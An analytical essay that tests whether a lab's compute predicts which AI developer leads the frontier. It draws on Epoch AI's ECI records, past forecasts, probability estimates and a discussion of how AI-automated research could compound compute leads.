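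Ownership figures suggest a wider gap. By Epoch AI's count, the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. But ownership figures understate the compute Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips abroad, where American export controls are easier to avoid. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance has also rented Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from a company based in Malaysia.

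Money limits them too. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Start-ups have much less. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at release.

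The shortage seems to have begun to hurt more in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a delay of up to nine months and blames export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on computing could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. If these delays happen, they will be better evidence that compute matters than any single ranking, because the same developers will have slowed after losing access to it.

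### Does ByteDance lead in China?

The Chinese developers are a second test of whether compute predicts rank. IFP considers ByteDance the best supplied with compute among them, so if compute determines rank, ByteDance should have the best Chinese model.

A firm's compute holdings don't appear to predict its position at the AI frontier. When Artificial Analysis ranked developers in early September 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai were both in the top six and ByteDance wasn't. Epoch AI's ECI data from the same month contain no ByteDance model. That absence is weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, much like Grok 4, was inefficient for the compute that went into it.

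ByteDance may have less compute left for research than its total suggests. Azhar and Petrovic report that more than half of China's AI compute goes to running finished models for consumers and businesses, and they name ByteDance's chatbot Doubao as the main example.

Among the developers that Epoch AI does rate, Moonshot ranked first in September, followed by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. The top three were within 2.2 points of each other and their intervals overlap, so any of them could have been the best. Alibaba's high rank fits its large budget, and MiniMax's last place fits its small one. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Moonshot's rank fits less well, since it is a start-up that did at least as well as Alibaba. A rank correlation like the one for the five American labs would require compute estimates for each developer, which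 aren't available, but the developer with the most compute doesn't seem to come first in either country's September rankings.

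## How well does compute forecast which firm will lead?

Compute has helped forecasters identify which firms can compete more than it has helped them pick the leader. In 2023, SemiAnalysis overestimated Google because of its chips. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis gave Google no chance of catching up, and Google topped a major ranking less than three months later. The MIT study's results also suggest that a modest lead in compute should often matter less than luck. A lab with about one and a half times its rival's training compute would have only a 57% chance of making the better model.

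### Google's chips and GPT-4

In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of that year and saw a clear path to twenty times by the end of 2024.

Patel and Nishball compared the number of advanced chips each company would add per quarter. To be cautious, they counted only Google's new TPUv5 chips and ignored the TPUs and GPUs it already used. They also assumed that OpenAI would quadruple its GPUs in two years, which they considered generous. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) presented their argument as a prediction that Google would win because it had the most top chips. Their argument was more careful, because they left open whether Google would be willing to release its best models.

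Google doesn't publish how much compute it uses to train Gemini, so outsiders can't check the fivefold and twentyfold figures directly. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owned about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, three and a half times as much as OpenAI used, so Patel and Nishball were right about the scale of Google's expansion. Their reasoning went wrong because Google DeepMind probably used only about 420,000 H100e of Google's total, 9% more than OpenAI used.

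OpenAI's compute also grew much faster than had been assumed. Epoch AI estimates that it about quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Some of this growth came from faster chips rather than more chips, but it still removed most of the advantage that Google seemed likely to gain from its chips.

Google's models didn't take the lead either. At the end of 2024, the best of them scored 7.5 points below OpenAI's o1 on the ECI. Among models without step-by-step reasoning, where pre-training matters most, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score, 135.2, but it led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than a point. A forecast of pre-training compute couldn't have accounted for step-by-step reasoning, the new method that put o1 ahead.

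### Five companies with enough compute

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a more cautious forecast. It listed five companies that were trying to build human-level AI and had enough compute to train frontier models: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It predicted that Google and OpenAI would still have enough compute in 2026, and that the other three plausibly would too.

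The essay describes the barrier to new competitors as "increasingly insurmountable" because of the size and cost of the largest training systems. In 2024, such a system had 100,000 H100s and cost $5 billion to $7 billion. For 2026, the essay uses OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, as the minimum, with 400,000 newer chips, a gigawatt of power and a cost of $35 billion to $45 billion.

It also looks at how the chips connect. Some systems link chips so closely that a group can work like one very large chip. A large reasoning model generates text much more slowly if it has to run across many small groups, and this slows reinforcement learning, which requires a lot of generated text. H100s form groups of eight, while Nvidia's newer racks join 72 chips and Google's TPUs form very large groups. Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic used heavily, forms groups only slightly larger than the H100's.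 By this measure, only Google and OpenAI clearly had frontier compute in 2025.

The list of five has held up well. No other company has set an ECI record since. The essay questioned whether xAI could raise the money for large data centres, but xAI got them. Its parent, SpaceX, reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The two companies rated safest in the essay were not the two most successful. Anthropic took the record in June 2026, while Google spent the summer well behind. Anthropic also rented TPUs and Nvidia chips, so its success doesn't show that small groups of chips are good enough. The barrier was also less complete than the essay suggests, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored the best models from Google, Meta and xAI in July 2026, probably with much less compute. The essay forecast access to compute rather than model quality, and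 it did that fairly well, but it was a worse guide to which firm would lead.

### Picking Anthropic despite its compute

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026. FutureSearch ranked five labs on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it gave more weight to talent and automation. It expected Google and OpenAI to share second place.

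The table compares each of FutureSearch's rankings with a likely order for November 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI.

| Ranking by | FutureSearch's order | Correlation with November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta | +0.8 |
| Data | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | −0.3 |
| Compute | Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | −0.7 |
| Talent | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | +1.0 |
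| Research automation | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | +1.0 |

The forecast looks good so far. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index and is about level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on one test, SemiAnalysis's new benchmark of 206 professional tasks, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues found it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

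The perfect correlations for talent and automation are weaker evidence than they look. Both rankings are opinions, and a forecaster who already admires a lab's models will probably rate its staff highly too. Anthropic and OpenAI are also nearly tied, and if OpenAI came first, the correlations would fall to +0.9.

FutureSearch's poor result for compute comes mostly from ranking firms roughly by the compute they own. It put OpenAI and Anthropic last because they relied on "other people's compute". Epoch AI's ranking by compute use, which puts Anthropic third, has a correlation of +0.7 with the likely November ranking. FutureSearch correctly judged that Anthropic could win but mistakenly thought it would have to do so with the least compute.

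FutureSearch also underestimated how quickly a lab can rent more compute. It thought OpenAI and Anthropic could at best avoid falling further behind, but Anthropic has since signed some of the largest compute deals in the industry.

### Writing Google off

In a note to clients on 9 July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that Meta and xAI would both likely pass Google in model quality by the end of the year. A month later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) quoted the note in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* and wrote that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero".

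People in the industry were saying that Google's next large Gemini model was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was then eight months old. Many of Google's reinforcement learning specialists had left. Growth in the use of Gemini through Google's own API had slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second.

Kan and colleagues argued nearly the opposite of what SemiAnalysis had argued about compute in 2023. They focused more on how many chips Google was giving up than on how many it had. More than 20% of the TPUs due to ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, on top of those it rented. They believed that Meta and SpaceX had kept the option to take back chips they rented out and give them to their own researchers, while Google had signed long contracts without that option.

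The "zero" forecast seemed right for a few weeks, as Google ranked behind both Meta and xAI on Artificial Analysis's index in early September. But on 28 October, 82 days after the forecast, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first. Google hasn't regained the ECI record, so the forecast hasn't failed on every measure. However, a forecast of zero leaves no room for error, and "state of the art" normally includes first place on a leading index.

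The July prediction is also likely to fail. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Carbon scored 1,609 points, still behind Meta's Muse Wonder (1,659) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (1,638). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Neon 1,700 points on the same test. In their November article, Kan and colleagues called Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

Google replaced DeepMind's leadership two days before the "zero" forecast. Kan and colleagues considered whether the new team could improve Google's chances, but decided that a slow, bureaucratic culture would prevent it. Much of the work on the first Gemini 4 model had probably begun under the old leaders, since it came out only eight weeks after the change. The forecasters could see the departures from Google and its disappointing released models, but apparently not how good its next models would be. DeepMind's compute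 should have made them more cautious, since a lab with that much compute can try again after a failure.

### Forecasting the compute itself

Compute is easier to forecast than model quality because large data centres take a long time to build. The LessWrong essay estimates that a gigawatt site takes at least nine months to build and that installing the chips takes another two or three. Much of next year's capacity is therefore already visible in satellite or aerial images.

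In July 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the growth of Meta's training compute to rival OpenAI's. The forecast was plausible by December, when Meta's lab had about as much compute in total as OpenAI used for research and training. Yet Meta's best released model was still Llama 4 Maverick.

A year later, Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. They tracked construction at five Meta sites of at least one gigawatt each, including one in Iowa where the full gigawatt was under construction within a year. Their total includes chips for advertising and recommendations. When they counted only the sites they could assign to Meta's AI lab, the lab's training compute was comparable to that of OpenAI and Anthropic. No one has yet estimated whether Meta has reached the projected level, but its models trailed the leaders by a wide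 margin in November.

Forecasts of the world's total AI compute have also held up. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected tenfold growth from March 2025 to December 2027, to 100 million H100e. At a steady growth rate, that implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, between Epoch AI's estimates for chips in operation (16 million) and chips owned (20 million). AI 2027 also projected that the two or three largest AI companies would each reach a share of 15 to 20%. OpenAI had about 11% of the compute in operation in December 2025, with two years of the forecast period remaining.

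### The sequence of records

A good forecast should at least beat a simple rule. Two such rules are that the current leader will stay in front and that the largest user of compute will lead. Both can be tested against the history of the ECI record. The table lists the 13 records set between September 2024 and June 2026 in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Days until the next record |
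|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
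| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | At least 84 |

GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and no later model in the data led for nearly as long. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts o1's lead at 98 days, apparently because it dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier. It finds that the leading models since GPT-4 held their position for a median of about seven weeks.

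Firms hold the lead for longer than individual models do, because a firm often replaces its own leading model. OpenAI led for three stretches of 200, 216 and 180 days in this period, and Google led between them for only 16 and 23 days.

Some changes of leader are too small to mean much. Three of the records beat the previous record by less than a point. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used for its analysis of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Claude Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0, so Anthropic's only record in the table depends on which edition is used.

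### Two simple rules

Estimates of compute use exist for the ends of 2024 and 2025, so both rules give a forecast on 1 January 2025 and another a year later. The next table shows each rule's score on the 11 records from 2025 onwards, and the share of days until 1 September 2026 when its predicted firm was leading.

| Rule | Pick for 2025 | Pick for 2026 | Records right | Days right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
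| The current leader stays | OpenAI | OpenAI | 8 of 11 | 80% |
| The largest user of compute leads | Google | OpenAI | 5 of 11 | 33% |

The rule based on the current leader did much better, but only because of 2025. Both rules predicted that OpenAI would lead in 2026 and missed Anthropic's rise.

The 2025 result depends on DeepMind's 9% compute lead over OpenAI at the end of 2024, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives OpenAI about 506,000, which would have made it the largest user. The compute rule would then have picked OpenAI for both years and done exactly as well as the other rule.

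The compute rule also uses information that forecasters didn't have at the time. Epoch AI first published its full set of estimates for the five labs in September 2026, whereas anyone could already look up the current leader.

Updating the pick after every record would not have helped. A forecaster who always expected the current record holder to set the next record would have been right 6 times out of 11, because each of Google's short leads would have caused two mistakes. A firm's history over several months was a better guide than its latest release.

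### Turning a compute lead into odds

Neither rule says how confident a forecaster should be. A rough probability takes five steps, shown here for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Start with compute use. In December 2025, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much as Anthropic.

The next step is to estimate how much of that compute goes into training. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research, which reduces OpenAI's lead to a factor of between 1.1 and 1.2. The share that went into final training runs in 2025 is unknown for both labs, so the simplest assumption is that both used the same share.

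A forecast should also account for the time a lab needs to install new chips and use them to build a model. A model released in early 2026 may depend partly on compute from a year before, when OpenAI led by a factor of 1.85. A forecast for 2027 should use the compute each firm is expected to have at the end of 2026, which is about equal.

The fourth step accounts for efficiency. The MIT study's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too close and too imprecise to favour either lab, so the calculation uses the same efficiency for both.

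Finally, allow for luck, meaning the differences between models that compute, release date and developer don't explain. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If these differences follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is then log₁₀(41) ÷ 2.56 = 0.63. For the difference between two independent models it is 0.63 × √2 = 0.89, so

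chance that lab A has the better model = Φ(log₁₀(A's compute ÷ B's compute) ÷ 0.89)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Compute lead | Example | Chance of the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | OpenAI over Anthropic, forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | OpenAI over Anthropic, research and training only | 52 to 54% |
| 1.46 | OpenAI over Anthropic, December 2025 | 57% |
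| 1.85 | OpenAI over Anthropic, December 2024 | 62% |
| 2.8 | OpenAI over xAI, December 2025 | 69% |
| 10 | A lab with a tenfold lead | 87% |

More precise estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would hardly improve the forecast. The result stays at 57% when the calculation includes Epoch AI's uncertainty about those estimates, because luck is a much larger source of error.

### How the assumptions change the odds

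Several of these assumptions are doubtful, and they don't all err in the same direction.

| Assumption | 1.46-fold lead | Tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 57% | 87% |
| Labs differ in efficiency as much as the study's ten major developers | 56% | 82% |
| Luck varies fivefold instead of 41-fold | 67% | Over 99% |
| Each lab makes five models and the best one counts | 61% | 95% |
| The richer lab makes more models, not larger ones | 59% | 91% |

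Treating all labs as equally efficient overstates how much compute matters. The chance that the lab with more compute will lead is closer to 50% when the forecaster doesn't know which lab has better methods. Good evidence that one lab is more efficient could raise or lower that chance a lot.

Assuming that training compute is proportional to a lab's fleet can overstate or understate how well fleet size predicts which lab will lead. Labs divide their compute differently, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and these differences also move the odds towards 50%. But a larger fleet allows more experiments, and the calculation leaves out their benefit.

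Allowing each lab only one model understates the value of compute. If both labs make five models, a single lucky or unlucky result matters less. The lab with more compute can also make more attempts. If every attempt used the same amount of compute and had the same chance of producing the best model, each lab's chance of having the best model would equal its share of the two labs' compute. In the example, the lab with more compute would have a 1.46 ÷ 2.46 = 59% chance.

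The 41-fold figure probably overstates the spread among the leading labs' flagship models. The study's sample includes small and specialised models, and a lab is likely to take more care with a flagship that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has measured the spread for flagships alone. If it's much narrower, even a modest compute lead is worth more than the basic calculation suggests.

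The same method works for more than two labs. With the compute estimates for December 2025 and the 41-fold spread, it gives OpenAI a 28% chance of having the best model, DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 20%, Meta 16% and xAI 10%. On these odds, the lab that uses the most compute is more likely to lead than any other lab, but it will usually not lead, and Anthropic's success in 2026 was not very surprising.

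OpenAI's earlier dominance is harder to explain this way. If it had a 28% chance of setting each record, and the records were independent, it would have set ten or more of the 13 only about once in 3,000 tries. OpenAI released models often, and five of its ten records came from "Pro" versions, which use extra compute to answer each question. It was also first with reasoning models. The calculation treats the records as independent, but a lab with better methods can keep its advantage for several releases. Past results therefore add information to a forecast based on compute estimates.

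## Will compute matter more as AI does more of the research?

Compute will probably matter more once AI agents do most of the research, because a lab can then use its chips to run those agents as well as to train models. A lead in compute could also compound, since more agents would find better methods, which would produce better agents. So far, there is good evidence that agents speed up research, but little evidence that the lab with the most compute gains the most from them.

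### Research labour from chips

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain some of the increase.

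The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures use the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so its real cost is presumably lower. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, much more than the roughly $350,000 that a junior researcher at OpenAI earns.

Even so, research agents probably use only a small part of OpenAI's compute. If 2,000 researchers each used an average of $5,000 of compute per working day (both numbers are illustrative), the total would be $2.5 billion a year, or 5% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Google or Meta could easily afford that. A compute lead will give a lab much more research labour only when labs want to run far more agents than their chips can support.

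People still do the work that agents do badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. OpenAI's staff also criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, even instantaneous agents could make the whole process at most five times faster, and a lab with better researchers could beat one with more chips.

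### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the rate estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

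In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which their organization, the AI Futures Project, wrote. They now expect AI to become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. These forecasts can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

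The AI 2027 scenario has been too fast in other respects. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later update raised that estimate to about 75%.

AI 2027 also assumed that the leading company would have 15 to 20% of the world's compute. That would come to 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, roughly ten times what OpenAI used in December 2025. But two or three companies would have shares of that size, so compute alone couldn't determine which of them led.

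Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so its speed-up doesn't show that the lab with the most compute benefits most. FutureSearch argued that the lab whose agents do most to improve its own research would win, and that a lack of compute wouldn't slow Anthropic much. METR's findings fit the first claim but are weaker support for the second, because Anthropic was adding compute very quickly.

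In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes more of the acceleration to compute. If AI helped Anthropic's researchers produce more ideas, the company had a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments. Neither side can settle the matter in public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

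### Experiments or labour

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much this can reduce the benefit of faster labour. Progress comes from better methods and larger training runs, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour must speed up by the square of that, four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required speed-up may now be nearer ten times, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up.

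Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the work. With equal weights,

research output = (½ × experiment compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

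When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour. The table shows what the formula implies for three values of σ.

| σ | Output with ten times the labour | Gain from doubling experiment compute, original labour | The same, with ten times the labour | Gain from doubling both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 41% | 41% | 100% |
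| 2 | 4.3 times | 46% | 21% | 100% |

If research labour and experiment compute are complements, cheap labour from AI agents makes experiment compute more valuable. If they are substitutes, experiments become less important, but the agents that replace them also run on chips. Once agents do nearly all the work, a lab that doubles its compute can double both labour and experiment compute, which doubles its research output however easily one substitutes for the other. While people do the work, doubling compute raises research output by only about 40%.

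The value of σ matters more for how fast the whole field advances, and the estimates conflict. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The basic estimate is that compute and labour are substitutes, but a second estimate, which allows for the growing size of leading AI models, is that they are complements. As models grow, each experiment near the frontier needs more compute, so a lab can run fewer such experiments even if it has more chips.

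Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an Epoch AI argument that uses a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited labour would raise research output less than sixfold in the formula above, though a value from manufacturing may not apply well to AI labs.

Reports from inside the labs suggest compute for experiments is scarce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Gemini researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would move about five times faster with ten times the compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI expects that compute may become more important "as other bottlenecks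 diminish". Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

### How a lead could compound

A rough calculation suggests that automating research could increase the advantage from a modest compute lead. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose one lab has 1.46 times as much compute as its rival, which was the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025. If the two labs have equal human staff, the first lab's software improves 1.46^0.45 = 1.19 times as fast. If agents do all the work and each lab runs them in proportion to its compute, it improves 1.46 times as fast.

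Suppose also that the smaller lab's methods become three times as efficient each year, an illustrative rate, and that the labs start level. The table combines the growing difference in efficiency with the difference in training compute, and uses the 41-fold spread from the MIT study to allow for luck.

| Who does the research | Richer lab's chance of the better model at the start | After one year | After two years |
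|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 61% | 65% |
| Agents | 57% | 67% | 75% |

Automation therefore makes compute a better predictor in this example, but the lab with less compute still has a one-in-four chance after two years. That lab could also improve its methods faster, despite running fewer agents, if its agents were much better.

### Leaks and withheld models

The calculation also assumes that neither lab learns from the other. If the smaller lab knew everything its rival had known six months earlier, and added its own discoveries since then, the richer lab's chance would never rise above about 62%.

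Labs have more reason to keep a method secret when it can speed up all their later research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

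A lab that stole a model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the developer's compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed, and it would have less compute to test the copies' ideas. Leaks would therefore help labs with little compute less than they do now, when a small team can sometimes use a borrowed idea well.

Developers currently sell their agents to competitors. Epoch AI points out that the richest labs could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Poorer labs could then no longer train on those models' answers or use them as researchers. Losing them as researchers might be the greater loss. In a 101-person survey cited in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

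But withholding a model is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for much of their compute by selling access to their models, and customers could move to a rival that released something almost as good. Labs therefore seem more likely to delay or restrict releases, as with Claude Mythos, than to stop selling access entirely. That would make public rankings less reliable, since a lab could be far ahead in its own research without having the best released model.

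### When the labs run out of room to grow

Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers what would happen if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two labs would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. A large share of the chips would have to shift from advertising systems and cloud customers to the two labs, which would need enough revenue to outbid those users.

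After that, the labs' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Without that acceleration, progress could continue, because companies could add chips each year and improve their methods.

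A concentrated supply would make compute a better predictor of which labs can compete, but not necessarily of which one leads. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had 40%, any other developer would have at most 20%, half as much as either of them. Compute would then strongly favour those two over the rest but would not indicate which of them was ahead.

Labs would also have to compete more for existing compute. They can all expand at once while chip production grows quickly, but once the leaders use most of the world's compute, one of them can gain a large share only if the other loses it.

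### Owners and renters

In 2026, the labs with successful models got more chips through the rental market. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic although it owned a competing lab, and Google supplied TPUs to Anthropic while its own models were behind. An owner that cares mainly about profit has good reason to rent to a lab with a better model, because that lab can earn more from each chip and pay more for it. Owners also gain from the chip shortage. Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, so the same revenue bought Anthropic and OpenAI less compute.

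Automated research could make chip owners less willing to rent to rivals, because the chips might help a rival build a lead that the owner could never close. If owners kept their chips for this reason, ownership would become a better predictor of who leads. But an owner's own AI agents would have to be good enough to use the chips well. Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests that having many chips is of limited use to a lab with weak methods.

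SpaceX could act fastest, since it can cancel its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. The damage might be limited, because Colossus 1 supplies 300 megawatts, about 5 or 6% of the capacity that outside forecasters expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. That share doesn't include the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic also rents.

Google matters more because it is much larger. It can't take back the chips it has rented out on long contracts, but it could keep more of the chips it hasn't yet promised to anyone. If its fleet tripled in a year, two-thirds of its chips at the end of that year would be new, so DeepMind's share could rise quickly without Google breaking any contracts.
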